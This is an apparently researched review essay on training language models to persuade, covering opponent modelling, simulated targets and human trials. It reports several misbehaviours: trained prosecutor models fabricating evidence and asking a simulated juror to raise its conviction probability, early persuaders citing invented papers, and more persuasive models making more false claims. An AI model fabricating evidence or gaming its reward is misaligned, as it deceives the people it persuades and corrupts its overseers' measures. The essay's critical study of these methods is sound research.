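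Some of the gain for beliefs probably comes from learning how the annotators phrase things. In one dialogue, a job applicant doubts that studying online privacy is relevant to a rural development project. The annotators labelled him as valuing digital infrastructure and being "uncertain about the effectiveness of online privacy". GPT-5 wrote that he thinks studying privacy is unnecessary and prefers to focus on infrastructure. Ma and colleagues present this answer as a failure. Qwen3-8B with the library wrote that he finds infrastructure interesting and is uncertain about the benefit of studying privacy. Its answer is closer to the label, but GPT-5's would hardly mislead a persuader.

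The strategy labels record what the persuader in the dialogue did next, even if another move would have worked better. Questions about the target's concerns make up less than 5% of those moves, so a persuader that follows the library will rarely ask one.

Training can use grades instead of labels when there is no single correct answer. He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained a model called RebuttalAgent to help researchers answer the reviewers who decide whether a conference accepts their papers. The model first writes a profile of the reviewer's overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise, and classifies the comment it is answering. It then plans a strategy and writes the reply, using relevant passages from the paper.

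In the first stage of training, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 wrote profiles, strategies and improved replies for 70,000 real review comments, and Qwen3-8B learned to imitate their output. The researchers left out comments that asked for new experiments, so that the model wouldn't learn to invent results. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model from the first stage graded new attempts. It scored the analysis on criteria such as the accuracy of the profile, and the reply on persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence. Smaller checks covered format and discouraged stock phrases.

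A separate evaluation model scored the results from 0 to 10:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on researchers' real replies | 6.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 7.96 |
| RebuttalAgent after the first stage only | 8.27 |
| RebuttalAgent trained without reviewer profiles | 9.04 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 9.21 |
| o3, prompted to follow the same three steps | 9.34 |
| RebuttalAgent | 9.42 |

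Leaving out the profiles lowered the score by 0.38 points, so they seem to help. But the grades can't establish whether a profile is right, because the model that judged its accuracy had only the review as evidence, like the model that wrote it, and nobody asked the reviewers what they had thought.

He and colleagues also trained a version of RebuttalAgent with the evaluation model itself as the source of reward. Its automatic score rose slightly, to 9.45, but human raters preferred the ordinary RebuttalAgent. When experienced researchers rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which model had written them, the new version got 8.96 and the ordinary one got 9.57. These raters had not taken part in the original disputes. The original reviewers sometimes raised their scores after reading the authors' replies, which is a real sign of persuasion, but He and colleagues used these changes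 only to help select training data for the evaluation model.

### Learning where the right answer is on record

BEDA avoids this problem by using games that fix what each player knows. In one, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar towards the wrong container. Li and colleagues supply a list of facts about the room and record which ones the burglar has been told. They then train a small model to estimate, from the conversation, which facts are true and which the burglar knows. They do not change the language model that produces the dialogue.

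The program uses these estimates to limit which facts the talking model receives. In this game, the model receives only facts the burglar probably doesn't know. In a second game, where two players try to identify a mutual friend, it receives only shared facts.

After training on 400 examples, BEDA's estimator was right 89% of the time in the burglar game. Averaged over seven language models, the homeowner fooled the burglar in 57% of games without belief estimates, 59% with random ones and 68% with the trained estimator. Most of the benefit depended on the estimates being accurate. ToMAP, by contrast, lost only 1.4 points out of 100 when random numbers replaced its estimates. This is probably because ToMAP's estimates are numbers in the prompt, which the persuader can overlook, whereas BEDA's determine which facts the prompt contains.

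Results from the game of mutual friends support this explanation. GPT-4 found the mutual friend in 75% of games without belief estimates, 76% with an earlier method called MindDial, and 82.5% with BEDA. MindDial gives the model every estimated belief and leaves it to select which to use. But Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with BEDA (31.9%) than without it (33.3%).

Choosing which facts go into the prompt doesn't control what the model says about them. In an example from the burglar game, the homeowner claims that a plastic box "has been untouched for a while", although the burglar's friend opened it three hours earlier. The method also requires someone to list the facts in advance, which is feasible for a room with two containers but much harder for a conversation about eating meat.

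*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) used 1,017 online conversations between real people, in which one asked the other to donate to the charity Save the Children. The participants had filled in surveys about their personality, moral views and values. The researchers turned 32 of these characteristics into 81 numbers and trained a small network to predict the numbers from the latest exchange.

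A reinforcement-learning program then uses this personality estimate and the conversation so far to choose among 27 strategies, such as stressing the charity's credibility. It usually carries out the chosen strategy with a sentence from the human conversations. The reward combines the donor's predicted agreement (weighted 0.4), the predicted donation (0.4) and a penalty if the donor later changes their mind (0.2). A Mistral language model plays the donor during training and testing.

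To check the estimates, Zeng and colleagues looked for weighted combinations of the predicted numbers that correlate with weighted combinations of the survey answers. The five strongest correlations were statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the network can predict any particular trait, and much of the variation remained unexplained. The survey answers also describe each person at only one time, so they can't be used to test whether an estimate that changes every turn is following a change in the person. The check applies only to the human donors, because there are no survey answers to compare with the Mistral donor's estimated personality.

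Versions of the program with the personality estimate generally earned more reward than versions without it. However, these rewards are predicted, and the predictions are poor. The models that predict them explain about 16% of the variation in donations, 6% of the variation in changes of mind and 1% of the variation in agreement. The higher totals could easily come from strategies whose rewards the models overestimate.

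### Accuracy, readability and tests with people

Most of these methods produce an opponent model that a person can read, but few compare it with anything outside the conversation:

| Method | What the researchers checked the inferred state against | Can a person read it? | What people did in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Nothing; it counts as good if the simulated conversation goes well | Yes, as sentences | Checked the judge model's reasoning |
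| Cheng and You | The persuader states none | No | Judged whether the target's reactions were plausible |
| Ma and colleagues | Annotators' reading of the dialogue | Yes, as labels and sentences | Six talked to the program; others compared its replies |
| He and colleagues | The model's own grade | Yes, as a profile | Rated replies to 100 comments |
| Li and colleagues | What the game lets the other player know | Yes, as a list of facts with probabilities | Nothing |
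| Zeng and colleagues | Survey answers from real donors | Only partly; 56 of the 81 numbers are compressed codes for categories | Supplied the original conversations |

None of the six studies measured whether a real person changed their mind. Ma and colleagues came closest, with six volunteers who each proposed five topics and talked to three programs. Five graduate students then compared the programs turn by turn. They found Qwen3-8B with the library more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26%. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step first, Qwen3-8B was more persuasive in 43% and less persuasive in 36%. The volunteers' own views before and after the conversations would have been better evidence than onlookers' opinions of the replies. Simulated targets are a doubtful substitute for real people, since Moore and colleagues found that language models with an ordinary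 prompt fail to reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation.

### Useful and accurate opponent models

Hwang and colleagues count a description of a partner's mental state as useful if it helps the agent reason about the partner and reach its own goals. Such a description can be wrong, and they say they aren't trying to recover the partner's one true mental state.

Suppose a man says he couldn't manage without meat because he doesn't know how to cook anything else. A persuader wrongly infers that he is short of money and replies, "Lentil soup costs almost nothing, and it takes twenty minutes in one pan." The man agrees to try it because it sounds easy. A method that selects training data by results would keep both the inference and the reply, teaching the model to infer money worries from similar remarks. Now suppose the persuader understands him correctly but replies, "Anyone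 can learn to cook." The man takes offence, the conversation scores badly, and the method discards the correct inference along with the clumsy reply.

Errors like these might average out over many conversations if the right inference led to better replies more often. But a more accurate inference increases the reward only when it changes what the persuader does. For example, an argument about money might persuade six in ten people who worry about money and four in ten who worry about their health, while an argument about health persuades three in ten of either group. The persuader should then talk about money to everyone, and training on results would not reward it for learning to tell the two groups apart.

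Two papers from the second half of 2026 found signs of this gap. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang et al., 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to bargain and schedule meetings on a user's behalf. The model infers what the other side wants, acts, and then predicts the other side's next move. Training on these written steps worked better than training on the actions alone in every negotiation task. However, skill at predicting the next move was associated with better outcomes, while skill at inferring preferences was not. A negotiator may do well by expecting a seller to counter-offer $80 without knowing why.

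*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) separates the two abilities more sharply. In games played by Qwen2.5-7B, learning to predict an opponent's actions was distinct from learning to report the opponent's beliefs. In one test, the model's belief reports had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always giving the same answer. Asking for these reports did not reliably improve its predictions. Beliefs that the researchers supplied guided its decisions more reliably than beliefs it had inferred itself. Similarly, o3 did far better in MindGames when it could see what the program valued.

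## Simulated targets and whether training on them carries over to people

Almost every persuader described so far practised on a language model that played the target, which is far cheaper than practising on people. ToMAP's training took 200 steps of about 400 seconds each, or roughly 22 hours. If each of the 128 examples in a step was one conversation, the persuader had about 25,600 conversations. Moore and colleagues paid Americans $2.50 for a session of about nine minutes in PersuasionTrace, their 2026 study of how beliefs change during a conversation. At that rate, the same number of conversations with people would have cost $64,000 and taken almost 4,000 hours of participants' time. Even very large trials with people are smaller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a tournament to find the best human persuaders, in which 1,154 people tried to persuade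 2,634 others in 9,475 conversations.

Unlike a person, a simulated target can also restart a conversation with no memory of it. Liu and colleagues had their persuader attempt each scenario four times, and rewarded the attempts that did better than the average of the four.

Training on people would also raise an ethical problem, because it would expose them to whatever a half-trained persuader tries, such as the invented papers that ToMAP cited in early experiments. Han and colleagues strongly discourage persuasion experiments that hide the AI's identity, because the changes of opinion could be irreversible. They also regard persuading a language model as useful in itself, since companies use models in customer service and conferences use them to review papers. Those uses don't depend on the skill carrying over to people.

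For most other purposes it matters a lot, because the persuader learns whatever persuades the simulated target. In the Old Bailey experiments by Wei and colleagues, training made prosecutors more likely to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". The reward depended on the probability of conviction that the simulated juror reported, so prosecutors got a higher reward by asking the juror to raise it. A human juror would probably find the request odd. The choice of simulated juror also affected how honest the prosecutor was. It fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a sceptical one.

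Language models may be particularly easy to exploit in this way. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that models are too easily persuaded. They also warn that a model may report beliefs that match those of whoever it is talking to, even if it would answer differently in a neutral setting. People's reports of their beliefs have a similar bias, but not necessarily to the same degree or in response to the same arguments.

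### What ToMAP's human readers checked

Han and colleagues tested whether their simulated target's ratings made sense to people. They picked 20 conversations that had ended with each of the target's five possible ratings, from "disagree" to "agree". Expert readers then judged the target's attitude from the dialogue alone, and chose the same rating as the target in 78% of the 100 conversations.

Guessing would match 20% of the time, since all five ratings were equally common. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is therefore

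(0.78 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.725,

where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is good evidence that the target's ratings fit what it writes. If the target wrote "You've convinced me" and then chose "disagree", the reward would be meaningless. But the readers did not say whether the arguments would have convinced them, or anyone else. Suppose ToMAP argues that a $15 minimum wage will close small businesses, and the target replies that it now has doubts about the policy. A reader can correctly report those doubts and still think the argument was weak. Han and colleagues treat the result as support for using language models as targets, which is more than this test can establish.

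### Whether models and people accept the same arguments

A more direct test compares a model's reaction to an argument with the reaction of a person who read it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) does this with ChangeMyView, the forum that supplied ToMAP's training claims, where people award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. They then had eight language models play the post's author and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

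Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so GPT-5.5's kappa means it matched the real author about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 38% of its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8%. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted a reply in 13% and wrongly rejected one in 31%.

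People and models also favoured different kinds of reply. People were more likely to award a delta when a reply used different vocabulary from their own post, whereas the models preferred replies that resembled it. Replies with definite words such as "certainly" were more likely to succeed with people, but these words had no clear link to success with the models. These are correlations, but they suggest that a persuader trained on such models could learn to echo the target's wording, and so become less persuasive to people.

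A delta is an imperfect record because the author may have ignored a good reply, and another person guessing on the author's behalf would also make mistakes. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. This weakens a common argument for transfer, because a persuader that succeeds with models it didn't train against, as ToMAP sometimes did, may be relying on tendencies that language models share and people lack.

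### How people's beliefs moved in PersuasionTrace

Moore and colleagues measured belief before, during and after a conversation. Each participant rated a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which was allowed to lie, then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or less and against it otherwise. The participant rated the claim again after each of GPT-5's messages, which were limited to 300 characters. Most groups had four-message conversations, and the researchers analysed 255 conversations. Participants changed their ratings more than a control group of only nine people did, both when they discussed set topics by text or voice and when they discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job.

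The most detailed results come from 84 people who discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. A program sorted them into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group barely changed their ratings and ended an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The 40 in the other group moved a long way early on, drifted partly back, and ended an average of 44 points closer. The average for all 84, about 23 points, describes neither group well.

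The researchers had set the program to find two groups, so the result doesn't show that people come in two types. They note that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. The early jump and partial retreat still matter for training because ToMAP's reward depends only on the target's next reply. An argument that caused a large but short-lived jump would receive the full reward, and the retreat would lower the reward for later arguments.

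GPT-5 persuaded people less when it did more to build its credibility, for instance by claiming experience. This link appeared in 32 of the conversations on set topics and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. The evidence is only correlational, but Chen and colleagues found that language models give credibility more weight than people do. A persuader that practised on models might therefore learn to present itself as an expert more often than it should.

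### A simulated target that keeps track of its beliefs

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated target around a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. They made a network for each of 27 claims, with about three and a half related beliefs per claim on average. After each message from the persuader, the target goes through three steps.

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It records which beliefs each claim bears on and how strongly, whether it supports the persuader's side, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
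2. A program adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, and the links carry the change through to the main claim.
3. A language model receives the new probabilities and writes the target's reply.

The second step uses a simple rule. Each claim has a force f, which depends on its relevance to a belief and on whether its style suits the target, since some simulated targets respond to logic, others to emotion and others to authority. It also has a score p, from 0 to 1, for how clearly it supports the persuader's side. If p is above 0.5, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by

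1 + 2f(p − 0.5).

Suppose the target assigns a probability of 0.5 to the belief that short videos damage attention. It assigns the main claim, that social media make people stupid, a probability of 0.8 if this belief is true and 0.3 if it is false, which gives 0.55 overall. The persuader then makes a clear and relevant point about attention, with f = 0.6 and p = 1. This raises the odds of the belief from 1 to 1.6, a probability of 0.62, and raises the probability of the main claim to 0.61. A single point therefore changes the target's beliefs only modestly, and changes only those it bears on.

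One language model proposed the related beliefs in the networks and the links between them, and another supplied the probabilities. None of this came from data about people. The target is orderly in a way that ordinary language models are not, but its starting assumptions about which beliefs go together still come from a language model.

### A persuader that only restates its claim

The researchers compared this target with two others, a plain language model and a language model with a description of the network in its prompt but no program to update the probabilities. All values in the table except the rank are on a 100-point scale.

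| Measure | Network target | Plain language model | Language model shown the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a person's beliefs | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Difference between arguing for and against a claim | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 | not tested |
| Extra movement for a persuader that only restates its claim | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 | not tested |
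| Rank of that persuader among six | 6th | 2nd | 1st | not tested |

The most revealing test used a persuader that made no arguments. At every turn it only stated that the proposition was true, or that it was false when assigned to oppose it. This persuader moved the plain language model 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did. In one case, the model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet stayed at 3% after four messages from GPT-5 but rose to 92% when the persuader only restated its position.

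That comparison counts movement in either direction. The ranking counts only movement towards the persuader's side, but the result was similar. With the plain language model as the target, the restating persuader came second of six, ahead of all but one of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and a large Qwen model. It came first when the target was the language model that had seen the network, and last when the target was the network itself.

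A persuader trained against the plain model could therefore have earned a high reward by repeating itself. ToMAP's scoring method cancels out the target's general tendency to agree but might not prevent this, because insisting that a claim is true could raise the target's rating of it and lower the rating of its opposite. Nobody has run this test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model ToMAP trained against, so it is unclear how much of ToMAP's success depends on such a flaw.

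The plain model was also much easier to move in one direction than the other on some topics. The language model that had seen the network did even worse. Its belief that felons should regain the vote rose by 92 points when GPT-5 argued in favour, but did not move when GPT-5 argued against the same claim from the mirror-image starting point. A persuader would get no useful feedback from the second conversation, however good its arguments were.

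The network target's resistance to mere repetition is partly built in. Its updating rule should give little force to a sentence that only restates the claim, because such a sentence contains little logic, emotion or authority. This resistance is probably more realistic than a jump from 3% to 92%, but Moore and colleagues did not test the restating persuader on people.

The human-likeness scores are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-5.4 assigned them after reading each conversation and its accompanying ratings, and it scored the network slightly higher than real people. The scores may therefore reflect something other than human-likeness, such as smooth and consistent changes of belief. The sample was also small. The paper reports 50 conversations from each source, although the group of people it names for this comparison had only 32.

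The simulated targets were almost equally accurate on a harder test, predicting what particular people would come to believe. Moore and colleagues gave each target the starting beliefs of a real participant, ran the conversation again, and compared the outcome with that of another person who had begun with similar beliefs. The network's average error was only a quarter of a point smaller than the plain model's. All three programs had smaller errors than a second human did, but this doesn't make them better models of people. Because individuals vary, a program that always gave a typical answer would also tend to be closer to a random person than another random person would be. The test covered a single claim, and the researchers describe it as a pilot.

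PersuasionTrace is more convincing about the flaws of ordinary simulated targets than about the accuracy of the new one. It shows that the choice of simulated target can determine which persuader looks best, but it has no data on how people react to the same six persuaders, so it can't show which ranking is right.

### Making simulated targets harder to exploit

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent easy victories by writing psychological rules into the target's prompt. Each target has a hidden reason for resisting. It may be certain of its view, feel that its identity is under threat, dislike pressure, or have mixed feelings. Pressure and repetition make it more resistant. If the persuader uses the same approach more than twice without progress, the target becomes permanently immune to that approach. A persuader that keeps restating its argument should therefore make very little progress with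 such a target.

The rules draw on established theories, but the researchers themselves chose details such as the limit of two attempts. A persuader could learn to change its approach after the second attempt because the simulator penalizes a third, though a real person might need to hear a good point three times. Liu and colleagues say they designed the environment for controlled training and do not claim it simulates people faithfully.

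Another approach is to vary the target, so that no single quirk pays off every time. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* builds targets from several equations for how people revise beliefs. In one of them, the target moves only part of the way to the correct Bayesian answer:

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian answer.

If a juror starts at 0.3, the evidence justifies 0.6, and χ is 0.5, the juror moves only halfway, to 0.45. Other equations describe people who neglect their starting belief or read too much into new evidence. Small persuaders trained against a mixture of such targets changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian ones. The advantage held against GPT-5-mini, but that is also a language model, so the result doesn't show whether training against varied targets helps with people.

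### Evidence on transfer to people

No published study appears to have trained a belief-modelling language model on simulated targets and then measured whether the model changes people's minds. Liu et al. and Moore et al. both call transfer to people an open question.

MindGames gives some reason for caution, although it involved no training. When persuaders had to find out what the target valued, humans were clearly better than o3 at persuading the rule-following program but not at persuading people, so results from the program would have been misleading about which persuader works better on people.

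For language models, the closest thing to a test of transfer involves a charity fundraiser, in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from existing conversations. A language model read each one to the end and suggested what the persuader should have said instead at various points. A second model then wrote how the conversation might have continued. The researchers had fine-tuned this second model on the original conversations because models without that training gave "overly agreeable" replies. They also made a more stubborn version from the least successful quarter of the conversations.

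The persuader learned from the old and new conversations together, and in a study with real people it did much better than existing dialogue agents. This suggests that training on simulated replies can carry over to people if the simulator has learned from real replies. However, the persuader did not keep an explicit estimate of the other person's beliefs, so we can infer little from its success about whether opponent modelling carries over.

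Hadoux and colleagues tested a program in 2021 that had an explicit model of the user's beliefs and concerns. It chose each argument by simulating the choices a user might make later in the conversation, and it based the simulated user on survey answers from real people. After a trial with human participants, the researchers concluded that the program was better than one without such a model, though the two programs produced similar average changes of opinion. The program was not a language model, so the trial is weak evidence about a system like ToMAP.

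A direct test would randomly assign people to talk to ToMAP or to the persuader trained the same way without the predictions. ToMAP's average lead against simulated targets was about three points out of 100. If the shifts in people's opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need around 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size. At the rate Moore and colleagues paid, 2,200 conversations would cost about $5,500. Cost is therefore a much better explanation for why researchers train on simulated targets than for why they haven't tested the results on people.

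## Whether knowing a person's beliefs makes arguments more persuasive

The largest trials with people test something simpler than an opponent model. Researchers give a language model information about some participants before the conversation, withhold it for others, and compare how much the two groups' views change. On political issues, the difference is very small. In MindGames, by contrast, o3's success with the scripted target rose from 6% to 65% when it was told what the target valued.

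### What advance knowledge added

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the biggest of these trials between December 2024 and May 2025. 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about political issues from a list of 707. Everyone first rated how much they agreed with a position and wrote down their reasons. The model received this information for only some participants, chosen at random.

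The researchers tried three methods of personalization:

| Method | What the system received | How it could use the information |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The person's initial score and written explanation | The persuader read them before it started arguing |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and importance of the issue | The persuader had trained on successful conversations, about half of which came with these details |
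| Reward model | The same full set | A second model used the details to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies |

Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization made the persuader about 5% more effective.

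Each method has a weakness that might explain the small gain. People may not know why they hold an opinion, which would make their written explanations a poor guide. A reward model can only choose among the drafts it gets, so knowing a person's particular doubt doesn't help if no draft answers it. The persuader may also have ignored the information it received, much as ToMAP did almost as well with random estimates as with good ones. But these weaknesses are different and all three methods gave similarly small gains, so it is more likely that the information didn't help much in this setting than that every method failed to use it.

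### What moved people more

Other changes to the persuader had much larger effects in the same experiments:

| Change | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the persuader information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
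| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 with GPT-4o, 3.60 with GPT-4.5 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. Fine-tuning on successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

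The persuader also received one of eight instructions about strategy, and two of these resemble opponent modelling. The "deep canvassing" instruction was to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing, and the "moral reframing" instruction was to connect its claim to the person's core values. Both did significantly worse than the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

This counts against the idea that learning about people is the best use of a persuader's time, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. A model that spends several turns listening has fewer left for arguments, and it may put someone off if it misjudges their values. Instructions tended to work better when they led the model to state more facts, and each additional checkable claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points.

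### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Many of those additional claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored over 50. On a sample of messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was lower in the conditions that persuaded people most.

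When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

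The researchers also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the combination of language model, training, instruction and personalization. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points. In each one, the persuader made about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

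False claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1-405B to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, they found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. A model that tries to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of true ones that support its case. In the Old Bailey experiments, by contrast, false claims were among the tactics that moved simulated jurors most.

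### More claims in less time

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether skilled persuaders can compete with AI. As human persuaders, they recruited members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (including four world champions) and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to provide information. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

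| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned more if they were more persuasive. The last row covers 43 of them who returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

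The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The researchers therefore ran another version of the AI with delays and message lengths similar to the debaters'. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). These limits also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and of how well they felt it understood them by 7.

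None of this required better knowledge of the other person. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because persuaders described their own strategy and may have turned to listening when facts weren't working.

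The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The researchers suggest several reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, making more claims partly replaces an opponent model. Suppose someone has twelve possible doubts about a policy and only one of them matters. A debater with time to answer three has a 25% chance of answering the right one by luck, so knowing which one matters would raise that chance by 75 percentage points. An AI that can answer nine already has a 75% chance, so the same knowledge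 would add only 25 points.

*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) mentions an earlier chatbot about genetically modified organisms that did no better than a plain list of arguments. This fits the account above, since choosing the relevant argument helps little when people can quickly read all of them.

The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had previously raised funds for. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later. The effects on attitudes lasted slightly better, but among people who returned after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the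 human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from short online debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to debate either another person or GPT-4, on a topic that people tend to have weak, moderate or strong opinions about. In half the conditions, the opponent could see personal details such as the participant's age, gender, education and political affiliation.

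GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The paper also expresses this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate. The two figures are equivalent, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644. The confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, which corresponds to winning between 56% and 72% of those debates. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive", mistaking how often GPT-4 did better for how much better it did.

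The comparison is between GPT-4 and people, so it reflects both GPT-4's general skill and the value of the information. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint, reports that GPT-4 also did better than people when it didn't have the details, but not significantly so (p = 0.31). As with the two programs in the tuition-fee trial, one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two conditions differ. Showing that the details made the difference would take a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without them, and the study had only 900 participants spread over twelve conditions.

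Such a study could not reliably detect a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 53,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Small trials will usually miss an effect this small, and those that detect it will overestimate it. This alone could account for much of the disagreement in the literature.

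A profile might also have helped more in these debates than it would in a long conversation, because a short debate gives an opponent few chances to learn about the other person.

### Answering people's own reasons

Personal attributes are weak evidence of what someone believes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, instead asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received the explanation and the rating, then argued against the theory over three rounds, which took about eight minutes.

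Belief in the theory fell by about 20% (from 80 to 64, for example) and had not recovered two months later. In the original analysis, participants' belief ended 16.8 points lower than a control group's in the first experiment and 12.3 points lower in the second. The conversations also reduced belief, though by less, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

*Science* issued an expression of concern about this paper in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers had themselves reported that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction of about 20% remained. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students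 have reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The effect therefore looks solid, though *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that similar conversations can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory.

The cause is less clear. The 2024 study rests on the plausible idea that believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal misses what convinced a particular person. But the control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, so the experiment shows only that a tailored, factual conversation works better than no argument at all. It can't show how much the tailoring contributed, because no participants talked to an AI that argued against the theory without knowing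 their reasons for believing it.

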